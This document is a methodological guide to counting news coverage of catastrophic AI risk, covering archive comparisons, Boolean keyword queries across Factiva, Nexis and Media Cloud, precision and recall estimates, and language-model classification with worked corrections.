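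The project's American series is the part most worth copying. It has tracked the same five newspapers since January 2000 (the Los Angeles Times, New York Times, USA Today, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post), so a change in the series cannot come from adding an outlet.

The world list has been less stable. It had 50 sources in 25 countries in 2014, and 74 in 38 countries by the time of the University of Colorado Boulder's *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change* (2018). MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* gives 131 sources in 59 countries for 2025, and *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2004-2026* (Aoyagi, Appelgren and colleagues, 2026) gives 127 in 58. Adding an outlet does little harm if the team also counts its articles back to 2004. If the team counts them only from the date the outlet joined, the total rises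 as the list grows.

Listing more outlets from a country also raises its total. To correct for this, Majid (2021), in *Press coverage of climate change analysed by country*, compared the average number of articles per outlet, which put Australia first and the United Kingdom second. This average doesn't correct for how much each outlet publishes.

The observatory's main weakness is that it reports raw counts. MeCCO found that global coverage fell by 14% in 2025 and was 38% below its 2021 peak. In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), Max Boykoff, who leads the project, attributes the fall partly to newsroom mergers and cuts. If newspapers published fewer articles of every kind, climate coverage would fall less as a share of all articles than it did in raw counts. *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (Mooney, 2025) reports that the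 communication researcher Mike Schäfer raised this objection and that Boykoff agreed the data don't adjust for the overall volume of coverage.

The missing denominator matters less when the change is large. Grist reports that the New York Times published 646 articles mentioning climate change in October 2021 and 221 in January 2026, a fall of 66%. The attention share could have stayed level only if the newspaper had cut its total output by about two thirds, which is hard to believe. The comparison does exaggerate the decline, because it starts in the month the Glasgow climate summit opened. But a moderate drop in total output could account for much of the 14% fall in 2025.

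Another long-running count, by the climate news site Carbon Brief, shows that even a fixed list of outlets depends on the archive. *How we track UK newspaper coverage of climate change* lists 13 daily and Sunday titles and counts only their print articles. The Financial Times is missing because the database doesn't hold it. The list includes the Independent and the Independent on Sunday, which stopped printing in 2016, so a print-only series that ran past that year would lose two of its 13 titles even if nobody changed the list.

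## Writing and testing a keyword query

An archive can supply the denominator of an attention share, but the analyst has to write the query that produces the numerator. For catastrophic AI risk, two queries are worth writing. The first is narrow, so its hits are mostly relevant, and its counts form the time series. The second is broad enough to catch almost every relevant article, along with many irrelevant ones, and is mainly useful for showing what the narrow query misses.

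### Building the query in steps

The first terms in the query, "AI" and "artificial intelligence", find most articles, but "AI" can miss some articles and match irrelevant ones. The New York Times has long printed it as "A.I.", which some archives may treat as a different word. Factiva shouldn't, because its guide lists full stops as optional (Dow Jones, 2012). Factiva also ignores capital letters, so a search for "AI" finds articles about the artist Ai Weiwei. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen had the full text of the Wall Street Journal and accepted "AI" only in capitals, which excludes the surname and web addresses ending in ".ai". It doesn't exclude Air India flight numbers, which begin with "AI". Shen also left out "LLM", short for large language model, because it can mean a Master of Laws degree.

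Words for catastrophe are harder to list because journalists describe it in so many ways, and people are bad at thinking of them all. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), King, Lam and Roberts asked students for keywords on familiar news subjects, and most of the words appeared on only one student's list. Their alternative starts with a small set of articles already known to be relevant and a much larger mixed set. Software learns to tell the two sets apart, then finds the articles in the mixed set that most resemble the relevant ones. It ranks the words that distinguish those articles from the rest, and the analyst chooses from them and can repeat the process with the new words.

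That method needs full text. An analyst without it can do something similar by hand by collecting about 30 relevant articles from each period, copying out the sentence that states the risk in each, and listing the words used. The articles should come from somewhere other than the draft query, such as the author pages of reporters who cover AI, or they will mostly contain words already in the query.

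The next step is to add a proximity rule, since an article can mention AI in its first paragraph and the extinction of the dinosaurs in its last. LexisNexis' *Search Connectors Quick Reference Card* (2017) equates 25 words with roughly a sentence and 75 with roughly a paragraph, so a limit of 20 words is a reasonable start. The rule must allow the words in either order. For example, "extinction" comes before "AI" in "the risk of extinction from AI", a phrase from a statement that hundreds of executives and academics signed in May 2023. Factiva's `w/10` operator requires the order typed, as University at Buffalo Libraries point out, so `AI w/10 extinction` would miss this phrase, while the `near` operator finds it.

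Exclusions come last and should be few, because they usually remove whole articles. This is a full narrow query in Factiva's syntax:

```
(
  ((AI or "artificial intelligence" or AGI or superintelligen*)
   near20
   ("human extinction" or "end of humanity" or "end of the human race"
    or "wipe out humanity" or "destroy humanity" or "kill everyone"
    or "kill millions" or "kill billions" or "loss of human control"))
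  or
  (((AI or "artificial intelligence" or AGI or superintelligen*)
    near20
    (extinction or existential or annihilat* or "lose control"
     or "losing control" or "loss of control"))
   and
   (humanity or humankind or mankind or "human race"
    or civilisation or civilization))
)
not ("Air India" or "Ai Weiwei")
```

The first half contains phrases that are fairly clear by themselves. The second half matches ambiguous words, such as "existential", only if the article also mentions humanity or civilisation. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. Before keeping the last line, the analyst should run the query with and without it and read the articles the line removes.

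The broad query drops the proximity rule and the exclusions:

```
(AI or "artificial intelligence" or AGI or superintelligen*
 or "machine intelligence" or "intelligent machines" or robot*
 or chatbot* or "language model" or "language models" or ChatGPT)
and
(extinct* or existential or apocalyp* or doom* or catastroph*
 or annihilat* or armageddon or humanity or humankind or mankind
 or "human race" or "human control" or "lose control"
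 or "losing control" or "loss of control" or "out of control"
 or rogue or takeover or "take over" or singularity or bioweapon*
 or "wipe out" or "wipe us out" or "kill us" or "kill humans"
 or "kill everyone" or "kill millions" or "kill billions"
 or "end of the world")
```

Most of this query's hits will be irrelevant, so somebody should read them or a language model should filter them before the count goes on a chart.

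Both queries fit within the 2,048 characters that Factiva allowed in 2012. Nexis uses `near/20` instead of `near20`, and its preferred wildcard is an exclamation mark rather than an asterisk. Media Cloud's proximity rule applies to words inside one pair of quotation marks, so the analyst has to write out each combination, as in `"AI extinction"~20 OR "AI existential"~20`.

### One string in three archives

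Changing the symbols is not enough, because archives also differ in the order in which they apply AND and OR. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed British press coverage of the subject. On 8 June 2023 she searched Nexis for:

```
'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'
```

She found over 2,000 English-language news articles since 2005, and about 200 when she narrowed the search to British newspapers. The search string has no brackets, so its meaning depends on how the archive interprets it.

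Nexis applies OR before any other connector. LexisNexis' *Search Connectors* lists OR first in its order of priority, followed by the proximity operators, AND, and AND NOT. That page covers the company's legal research products, but LexisNexis refers Nexis users to the same list in its advice on brackets. LexisNexis' *How are Multiple Connectors Processed?* gives the example `school AND rugby OR football OR game AND injury`, where OR groups the three sports words before AND connects them to the other terms.

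Factiva applies AND before OR, so a 2012 Dow Jones guide corrects `wheat and pesticides or herbicides` to `wheat and (pesticides or herbicides)`. The rule may have changed since then and is worth testing.

Media Cloud doesn't document the order in which it applies operators. Its index runs on Elasticsearch, whose query language works from left to right instead of following the usual rules of precedence. It marks each term as required or optional, and a later operator can change the mark on an earlier term. Media Cloud requires all terms by default. If it passes the string on unchanged, "existential risk" should end up required and both AI terms optional, so the AI terms would have no effect on which articles match.

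| Archive | Likely reading | Articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nexis | "existential risk" AND (AI OR "artificial intelligence") | Those that contain the phrase and mention AI |
| Factiva | ("existential risk" AND AI) OR "artificial intelligence" | Everything that contains "artificial intelligence", and a few more |
| Media Cloud | "existential risk", with both AI terms optional | Everything that contains "existential risk", including articles on climate change or asteroids |

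Nerlich's total fits the first reading. If Nexis had returned every article containing "artificial intelligence" since 2005, the total would have been far above 2,000. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, collected 91,930 articles with AI search terms from 266 news sites in less than three and a half years. Nerlich got the search she presumably wanted, but anyone who tried to repeat it by pasting her string into Factiva would get a count of AI news in general.

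Brackets remove the problem in all three archives. To find out how an archive parses a string without brackets, the analyst can run that string and the three bracketed versions on one month of coverage and see which bracketed version returns the same count.

Other conventions differ too:

| | Nexis | Factiva | Media Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| `existential risk` without quotation marks | Either word (Nexis Uni, 2017) | The exact phrase | Both words, anywhere in the article |
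| Within 10 words, either order | `near/10` | `near10` | `"word1 word2"~10` |
| At least three mentions | `atleast3(extinction)` | `atleast3 extinction` | Not documented |
| Operators in capitals | Advice conflicts | Optional | Required |

LexisNexis says in one place that connectors should always be in lower case and in another that case doesn't matter, so lower case is the safer choice for LexisNexis searches.

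### Typical false hits and misses

"Existential" produces more false hits than most words on the list. Nerlich quotes a journalist who remarked in 2022 that the word once referred to personal angst and had come to mean the fate of the planet. Businesses also use it for threats to their own survival. The narrow query excludes such articles unless they also mention humanity or civilisation. A column about the future of books may well mention one of these and still match.

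Film reviews are another common false hit, but excluding film titles would also remove relevant articles. When Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies", so `not Terminator` would drop reports on one of the first institutions in the field. Excluding *Transcendence* would drop a well-known warning about AI that Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote for the Independent in 2014, prompted by the film.

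Nexis has a narrower kind of exclusion. The string `existential not /5 (publisher or business)` rejects "existential" only when "publisher" or "business" appears within five words of it. LexisNexis' documentation is unclear about whether one such use excludes an article that also uses "existential" elsewhere without those words nearby, so researchers need to test the operator on a few known articles.

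Missed articles are harder to notice because they never appear in the results. On the day of Nerlich's search, many newspapers reported a warning from an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI could become powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. A report that kept to that wording would contain neither "extinction" nor "existential". Articles about loss of control are even harder to find, because journalists seldom use that phrase. They write that a system "went rogue", "escaped" or "stopped taking orders", and most articles containing those words are about something else. For that reason, the narrow query omits "rogue" and misses some relevant articles, while the broad query includes it.

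AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Search systems use brackets to group terms, so typing the expression as printed may cause an error or search for something else. The term `doom*` in the broad query should find it in archives that split the expression at the bracket.

A query can usually omit the names of new models, because an article about a new model nearly always mentions AI somewhere. Omitting them can cause problems when the query has a proximity rule. An article might introduce GPT-5.6 Sol as an AI model in its first sentence and, 60 words later, quote someone who fears that its successors will "wipe out humanity". A rule that requires an AI term within 20 words of a risk term would miss that passage. The analyst can add the leading models' names to the AI terms, but then has to update the list as new models come out.

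A query may miss an article because the archive doesn't hold it, so analysts should check for this before rewriting the query. Nerlich mentions that a BBC summary of the dangers of AI, published on 30 May 2023, was absent from her collection. Its wording may not have matched her query, but she had also limited the search to newspapers, and the BBC is not a newspaper. Searching for the exact headline would show whether the archive holds the article.

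### When the vocabulary changes

The first British article Nerlich found dates from 2007, though she points out that people had been discussing the dangers of AI for much longer. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips. The phrase "existential risk" reached a wider press only with the Cambridge centre in 2012, so a count of that phrase partly measures how the phrase spread. When Nerlich began drafting her article in 2023, she had heard of "alignment" only in connection with car tyres, but she was seeing the word everywhere by the time she finished.

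All but the last of the wordings below come from her survey. The right-hand column shows whether the narrow query would find an article that used only that wording.

| Year | Wording | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI "could spell the end of the human race" | Yes |
| 2015 | AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | No |
| 2016 | An "intelligence explosion" | No |
| 2020 | "Unaligned AI" | No |
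| 2023 | The "risk of extinction from AI" | Only if the article also mentions humanity or civilisation |
| 2026 | A researcher's "p(doom)" | No |

Most real articles use several of these wordings, so the query does better than you would expect from the table. But a keyword list still works best for the years in which its author read the news. Suppose the press publishes 100 relevant articles in 2015 and 100 in 2026. A list written in 2015, with terms such as "singularity" and "intelligence explosion", might find 80 of the 2015 articles and 40 of the 2026 ones, so coverage would appear to halve. A list written in 2026, with terms such as "rogue agents" and "p(doom)", might do the reverse, and coverage would appear to double.

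The AI terms go out of date too. Allaham and colleagues used 40 of them for news from January 2020 to June 2023, including "Stable Diffusion", "Predictive Policing" and "Virtual Reality". The list contains "General Artificial Intelligence", a word order few journalists use, but neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It suited a study of everyday harms from AI in those years. In a search for 2026 coverage of catastrophic risk, it would miss articles that discuss "superintelligence" without using any listed term, and "Virtual Reality" would bring in many irrelevant ones.

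The best remedy is to combine words from every period into one list and run the whole list over every year. Adding new words only from the date they became popular would create a jump in the count at that date. A second line on the chart can count only plain, old expressions such as "human extinction" and "end of humanity" for comparison. If the count for the full query rises steeply while the count for the plain expressions barely changes, new jargon may be matching more irrelevant articles.

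Two scholars writing in The Conversation collected every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in the New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post from 1980 to 2023, then removed those about religion and entertainment. That left 9,380 articles mentioning nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was nearly absent until 2015, but in 2023 it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war did, for the first time. "Apocalypse" was in common use throughout the period, so new jargon probably doesn't explain the change. But the count includes articles that mention AI and use the word about something else, and it misses articles that discuss AI risk without using the word.

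### What a broad dictionary measures

Shen's study of the Wall Street Journal uses a query that covers AI risk of every kind. Its dictionary has 33 terms for AI and 139 for risk. The risk terms are forms of 22 basic words, including "risk", "threat", "fear", "doubt", "worry" and "crisis". An article counts if it contains at least one term from each list, however far apart. From January 2016 to December 2025, 7,787 of 387,051 articles qualified, or 2.0%. The yearly share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

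None of the 22 basic words is specific to catastrophe, and most of them appear in a business newspaper's articles on any subject. If 40% of all articles contain a risk word and the share mentioning AI rises from 1% to 19%, chance alone would raise the share matching both lists from 0.4% to 7.6%. These inputs are invented, but the result is close enough to the real series to show that the real series could rise steeply without any change in how often the newspaper discusses the dangers of AI.

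Some matches were accidental. One article about Harvard's endowment matched because it mentioned government threats to universities and, separately, the "beneficial use of artificial intelligence" at MIT. Another was about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Other articles were relevant despite their unlikely headlines. "Hollywood Actors Join Writers on Strike" contained a full paragraph on the fear that AI would replace writers and copy performers' likenesses.

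Shen read 360 of the articles to decide which topics to keep in the study, not to measure precision. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, had sorted the collection into 18 topics, and Shen read the 20 articles it ranked as most typical of each. Shen counted an article as relevant if its title clearly named a harm from AI or at least one paragraph explained such a harm. GPT-5.6 Sol applied the same rule as a second reader, and Shen made the final decision. Shen kept the 14 topics with at least five relevant articles.

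The published results add up to 165 relevant articles out of 360, or 46%. This is not a reliable estimate of the query's precision, because Shen sampled 20 articles from each topic regardless of its size, which gives small topics too much influence on the total. The 20 were also the purest examples of their topic, so articles that mix several subjects had little chance of selection. The topic on analysts and market shares had no relevant articles among its 20, while the one on AI models and chatbots had 18. The true precision could be well below 46% if the first topic is much larger than the second, or well above 46% if it is much smaller. Shen did not sample articles outside the 7,787, so recall is unknown.

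The series has little to do with catastrophe, as the next step shows. Shen compared the 50 most prominent words in each of the 14 topics with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven domains. The domain that includes AI pursuing its own goals, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", had zero weight in every topic, as did discrimination and human–computer interaction.

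The Wall Street Journal did cover the subject. Shen's examples of relevant articles include one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". But Shen matched whole topics to the catalogue, not individual articles, and stories about extinction were evidently too few, or too similar in vocabulary to other AI news, to form their own topic. They probably ended up in the topic on models and chatbots, whose most prominent words include "google", "data" and "tool". The method assigned 71% of that topic to malicious use and 29% to privacy and security. It also sets all but the closest matches to zero, so a faint resemblance to AI safety would not appear in the results.

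The labels can be odd even where the weight isn't zero. A topic about students, schools and universities was labelled entirely as malicious use, perhaps because the catalogue's definition of fraud mentions plagiarism in education. Malicious use also includes weapons that cause mass harm, so that domain may contain some of the coverage of catastrophic risk, mixed with coverage of scams and battlefield drones.

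The largest peaks in Shen's series for social and environmental harm, in 2024 and 2025, came from articles about data centres' electricity and water use, their carbon emissions and how few permanent jobs they create. The overall share reached 7.70%, but many of the articles it includes could be about power bills, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect growing concern about disaster.

### Measuring precision and recall

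For its own query, the team should draw a random sample of hits, apply the coding rule and calculate precision, the share of hits that are relevant. With a sample of 200 hits and a precision of 0.60, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The sample must exclude articles the team used to choose the search terms, since the query already fits those. If the series has separate lines for passing mentions and for articles mainly about the risk, each line needs its own precision estimate.

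Recall requires a sample from outside the query. Drawing it from everything else in the archive rarely works, because relevant articles are so scarce there. If 100 of 100,000 remaining articles are relevant, a random sample of 500 will most likely contain none. The broad query makes the search manageable. In *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006), Stryker and colleagues set out how to test search terms for precision and recall, with American news about cancer as their case. The following example applies the same measures to AI risk:

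1. The narrow query returns 1,000 articles. A sample gives a precision of 0.60, so about 600 are relevant.
2. The broad query returns another 9,000 articles that the narrow one missed.
3. Coders read a random 450 of those 9,000 and find 10 relevant articles, or 2.2%. That implies about 200 relevant articles among the 9,000.
4. Recall is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75.

This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 10 articles. Sampling error alone means that recall could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.86. The estimate is also probably too high because it leaves out articles that both queries miss. One way to find such articles is to read everything one outlet published about AI in a few ordinary weeks and check how many of the relevant pieces the broad query finds. The Guardian is a good choice because its archive supplies full text.

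The team then has to repeat both tests for each period. Sensible boundaries are dates when the vocabulary or volume of AI news changed, such as the launch of ChatGPT. A series from 2015 to 2026 realistically needs at least three or four periods, which means coding a couple of thousand articles in all.

### Correcting the count

With both figures, the analyst can estimate the number of relevant articles:

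```
relevant articles = hits × precision ÷ recall
```

Multiplying by precision removes the false hits, and dividing by recall adds back the articles the query missed. The next table compares the example above with a later period in which journalists mention AI far more often and use words the query happens to contain.

| | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |
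| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Relevant hits | 600 | 900 | +50% |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 | |
| Estimated relevant articles | 800 | 1,000 | +25% |

The number of hits triples, but the estimated number of relevant articles rises by only a quarter. Most of the additional hits are irrelevant, and some of the relevant ones are of a kind that the query used to miss. An analyst who measured the query's precision and recall only in the earlier period and applied them to both periods would estimate 3,000 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 2,400 relevant articles in the later period, and would report that relevant coverage had tripled.

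Even the 25% rise is uncertain, and the true number may not have risen at all. If the later precision of 0.30 comes from 200 hits, its margin of error is about 6 points, which puts the estimate for that period between roughly 790 and 1,210, even without counting uncertainty about recall. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many coded articles, so it makes sense to have the coders focus on the periods the analyst most wants to compare.

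The correction works better for whole periods than for single weeks. Precision can fall sharply in a week when a film about killer robots opens, and the average for the period won't reflect that. Changing the correction between periods also creates a step in a weekly line at a date the analyst chose. The analyst can avoid this by charting the uncorrected weekly hits, labelled as such, next to a corrected total for each period.

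## Classifying articles with trained models and language models

A keyword query tests only which words an article contains. Researchers can use the query's precision and recall to correct its total for a whole period, but not to identify which articles are relevant or to tell whether an article is mainly about the risk or only mentions it in passing. A classifier can do both if it has the article's text. Some classifiers are trained on articles that people have labelled, while others are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction.

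### A wide query, then a classifier

Researchers usually collect candidate articles with a broad query, then use a classifier to apply the coding rule to each one. The query should be broad because the classifier can reject false hits but can't recover articles the query missed. For catastrophic AI risk, the broad query from the previous section is a suitable first stage.

The largest news series built this way is the AI-GPR index of geopolitical risk. Iacoviello and Tong started with 8.5 million articles from three American newspapers. They narrowed these to 4.6 million with a query of 37 terms, such as "war", "crisis" and "treaty", then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score each one from 0 to 1. About 1.2 million scored above zero. To test the query, they ran the model on 2,000 random articles that the query had rejected, and 0.9% scored above zero. That implies the query missed about 35,000 articles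 among the 3.9 million it rejected, or roughly 3% of all those the model would have scored above zero.

Classifiers need text, which Media Cloud and GDELT don't supply, so the analyst has to fetch the pages or use a licensed archive that permits this kind of analysis. How much of each article to use depends on what the series counts. Iacoviello and Tong gave the model only the headline and the first 2,000 characters. When they rescored 1,050 articles using the full text, 86.7% kept the same score, but the average score rose by almost a fifth. For AI risk, a short extract would miss many passing mentions, as happens with paywalled articles in Media Cloud.

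### Training a model on labelled articles

A supervised model learns from examples. Coders apply the rule to a set of articles, and the analyst splits the set into a training part and a test part. Software finds patterns in the training articles that predict the coders' labels. The analyst then compares the model's labels with the coders' on the test articles, which were not used in training. If the match is good enough, the analyst runs the model on all the remaining candidates.

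The simplest trained model, naive Bayes, uses word counts and ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "AI will destroy humanity" from "humanity will destroy AI". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its successors represent each word in context. They are already trained on a lot of general text, so they need fewer labelled examples.

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) used 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic from Media Cloud. They trained Naive Bayes and BERT-type models to filter out articles that mentioned mpox only in passing. Two coders labelled 500 articles and agreed on 98.8% of them. The researchers trained Naive Bayes on 300 of these and the BERT-type models on 200.

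Those numbers would be too small for catastrophic AI risk. About two thirds of the mpox articles were relevant, so 200 training articles contained plenty of relevant examples. If only 8% of the candidates are relevant, as in the previous section's example, 200 random articles will contain about 16 relevant ones, too few to cover the many ways journalists describe a catastrophe. The analyst can add relevant examples by taking many of the training articles from the narrow query's hits. The test articles must still be a random sample of the candidates, or the measured error rates won't apply to them.

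Most of the cost is the coders' time. At three minutes an article, they need 75 hours to label 1,000 training articles and 500 test articles. The trained model then costs almost nothing to run, and the analyst can save it and reuse it unchanged for years. Like a keyword list, it can miss new vocabulary, so the coders have to label some articles from every period.

Before language models became widely available, the main question was whether training a classifier was worth the extra work over using a dictionary. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues, 2021) found that trained models did better than dictionaries at measuring the tone of New York Times coverage of the economy. The paper also found that a team with a fixed amount of coding time should label more articles rather than have several people label the same ones. That advice probably also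 applies to finding articles on a rare subject, though this is a different task from measuring tone.

### Giving a language model the rule

A language model needs no training articles, only instructions. A prompt for the coding rule in this reference could read:

```
Decide whether the article below raises the possibility that,
in the real world, AI could cause
  (a) human extinction,
  (b) a permanent loss of human control over AI or society, or
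  (c) a million or more deaths, stated or plainly implied.
The article may assert, report, doubt or mock the possibility.
It must describe the outcome itself. Do not infer it.
The plot of a film or novel does not count.
Most articles will not qualify.
```

Return:
  quote: the sentence that describes the outcome, copied exactly,
         or "none"
  parts: a, b, c or none
  level: 0 = does not qualify
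         1 = one or two sentences on the risk
         2 = three sentences or more
         3 = the headline or first 100 words present it as the subject
```

Asking for the quotation makes the label easy to check. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the article, and a coder can judge many cases from the quotation alone. The prompt for the AI-GPR index has a similar rule about fiction, which gives films, books, obituaries and anniversaries a score of zero unless they mention a current risk.

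Classifying articles with a language model is cheap. Iacoviello and Tong paid about $450 for around 4.5 million articles, or $0.0001 each. At that price, 100,000 candidates would cost $10, or perhaps $30 to $50 with full text. A stronger model costs more but is still affordable with so few candidates. In the earlier example, a language model would save the 50 hours spent labeling training articles, but people would still have to spend 25 hours labeling a test set.

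In tests on news, Kunjar and colleagues found that their human coders consistently outperformed the generative models, and that smaller trained models sometimes did too. They concluded that some human checking was always necessary to choose the right model. Earlier work they review found that GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, depending on the dataset. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to a 2026 model's accuracy. The variation between datasets is still a reason to test a model on coverage of catastrophic AI risk.

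GPT-4o-mini did fairly well at identifying geopolitical risk. Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles by hand, and their scores matched the model's on whether an article contained any risk in 91.6% of cases. The disagreements almost cancelled out, with 4.0% of articles marked as containing a risk only by the model and 4.4% only by the human reader.

### Studies of AI news

Researchers have used language models on AI news in several large studies, but none of them was designed to count coverage of catastrophic risk.

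In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared how newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East write about AI. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in 12 outlets on Factiva returned 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. To remove passing mentions and articles about Air India, they tested four filters on 100 labelled articles. The best one kept an article if GPT-4o listed AI among its three central topics. That left 8,924 articles, or 18.5% of the original set.

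The filter's weighted F1 score was 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weighted version averages the scores for relevant and irrelevant articles according to how many there are of each. When most articles are irrelevant, the weighted score can be high even if the filter finds few of the relevant ones. If 18.5% of the labelled articles were about AI, a filter that rejected everything would have scored 0.73. The filter also selects articles about AI, not about its risks, so it would probably drop an article on nuclear strategy that warns in one paragraph of an AI system starting a war.

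Among articles about AI, 33.1% of those from North America were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But Piper and Pearman also sampled 4,000 of the rejected articles, and 40.8% of the North American ones were negative. They concluded that North American newspapers' negativity about AI largely reflects how negative they are in general. A comparison group like this would be useful in any study of whether AI coverage has become more alarmed. Theirs has a flaw, because the question in the published prompts is how a story represents AI, which is an odd thing to ask about articles that barely mention it.

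Allaham and colleagues studied coverage in six countries, using GPT-4o to summarise each negative impact of AI in a sentence and then sort the sentences into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They found negative impacts in 12,385 articles from 105 web domains. "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" appeared in 2,366 of these articles, or 19.1%. The share ranged from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel. It is a poor measure of how often the press covers catastrophic risk, because the domain includes both extinction and faulty software.

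Allaham and colleagues checked the sorting on 300 hand-labelled sentences and report an F1 of 1.00 for this domain. The sentences cover seven domains, an average of about 43 each, so the true error rate could easily be several percent despite the perfect score. The prompt printed in the appendix lists 32 categories from their 27-country study instead of the MIT domains, so nobody could repeat the sorting from it.

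The 27-country study has a category for existential risk, which covers the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI. Allaham and colleagues began with a list of risks from government and company policies, read 1,060 summaries by hand, and created new categories, including this one, for those that didn't fit. The category accounts for the 7.24% of harm-reporting articles mentioned in the first section. Its examples also include losing control of AI systems, so in practice it is close to the coding rule used here.

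Reading by hand probably revealed the existential risk category. In their 2024 study, Allaham and colleagues had used a topic model to find the categories, and none of the ten it produced was about existential risk. The model had probably grouped coverage of extinction under broader topics, as in Shen's study of the Wall Street Journal.

In the 27-country study, coders judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no real harm. GPT-4o recognised only about five of these and assigned the rest to risk categories. A model that has to choose from a long list of risks may tend to pick one, which is why the prompt above includes a note that most articles will not qualify.

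### The AI-GPR index and its keyword version

The AI-GPR index is a good test of how much a language model changes a series, because a keyword version exists for the same newspapers and dates. The keyword version follows Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), who count articles in which words such as "war" appear close to words such as "threat". The two daily series have a correlation of 0.69 from 1960 to 2025, so they share the main peaks but differ considerably in detail.

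The keyword version is more erratic. Both series average 100 over 1985 to 2019, but the highest daily value is 1,200 for the keyword version and 718 for the AI version. Some of the difference comes from false hits. Iacoviello and Tong rejected 13.3% of the articles the model had flagged in their sample, compared with a published figure of 21% for the keyword method. The articles they rejected all had low scores.

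| Period | How the AI version differs | Explanation by Iacoviello and Tong |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | Higher | The keyword list misses the language of the time |
| Bosnian War, 1992–1995 | Higher | The model recognises a long conflict better |
| After the start of the Iraq War | Falls faster | The model ignores articles that mention the war in another context |
| Since 2010 | Similar, slightly higher recently | Newer risks such as cyberwarfare lack the old keywords |

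These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses until someone reads the articles on which the two versions disagree. An analyst with two versions of an AI-risk series should read a sample of those articles for each period in which the versions diverge. Fifty articles that only one method flagged would usually be enough to show which version to trust.

### Why rare subjects are hard

A classifier that works well on a common subject can fail on a rare one. If 2% of 10,000 candidate articles are relevant, a classifier that flags 90% of the relevant articles and 1% of the irrelevant ones will flag 180 relevant articles and 98 irrelevant ones, so about 35% of the articles it flags will be irrelevant.

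| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 98 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| All candidates | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 278 of the 10,000 articles (2.78%), and only 180 of those, or about 65%, are relevant. It wrongly flags just 1% of the irrelevant articles, but there are so many of them that these errors number more than half the true hits. If 20% of all the articles were relevant, 96% of those flagged by the same classifier would be relevant. If 0.5% were, the figure would be only 31%.

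In the AI-GPR evaluation, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 86% of the articles the human reader considered relevant and 5.7% of those the reader did not. These error rates are acceptable for geopolitical risk, which the reader found in 30% of the sample. If a subject appeared in only 2% of articles, the same rates would mean that more than three quarters of the flagged articles were irrelevant.

The wide query reduces false positives by removing most irrelevant articles before the classifier runs. In the previous section's example, it left 10,000 candidates, about 800 of them relevant. A classifier that flags 90% of relevant articles and 1% of irrelevant ones would flag 720 relevant and 92 irrelevant articles, so 89% of its hits would be right. The real figure would probably be lower, since the irrelevant articles that remain are the most similar to relevant ones.

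False hits also flatten trends. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the flagged share rises by only 64%, from 2.78% to 4.56%, because the false hits stay almost constant.

### Correcting the flagged share

Flagged articles are either relevant articles that the classifier caught or irrelevant ones that it flagged by mistake. Writing *p* for the true share of relevant articles, TPR for the true-positive rate (the share of relevant articles flagged, which is the same as recall) and FPR for the false-positive rate (the share of irrelevant articles flagged):

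```
flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR
              = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
```

In the example, p = (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%, which is the true share.

The previous section used a different correction, hits × precision ÷ recall. The two corrections give the same answer when the analyst measures the error rates in the period being corrected, but differ when the analyst carries the rates over to another period. Precision depends on how common the subject is. In the example, it rises from 65% to 79% when the true share doubles, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The true-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on the share in this way, so they are safer to carry over.

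The correction lowers the share of harm summaries classed as existential in the 27-country study from 3.45% to 2.4%. GPT-4o labelled 1,647 of 47,731 summaries as existential. The hand-coded counts in the first section give a true-positive rate of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.17% (12 of 1,022), which reduce the estimated number to about 1,160. But the false-positive rate is based on only 12 errors, and sampling error in that rate alone means the true share could be anywhere between about 1.5% and 3%.

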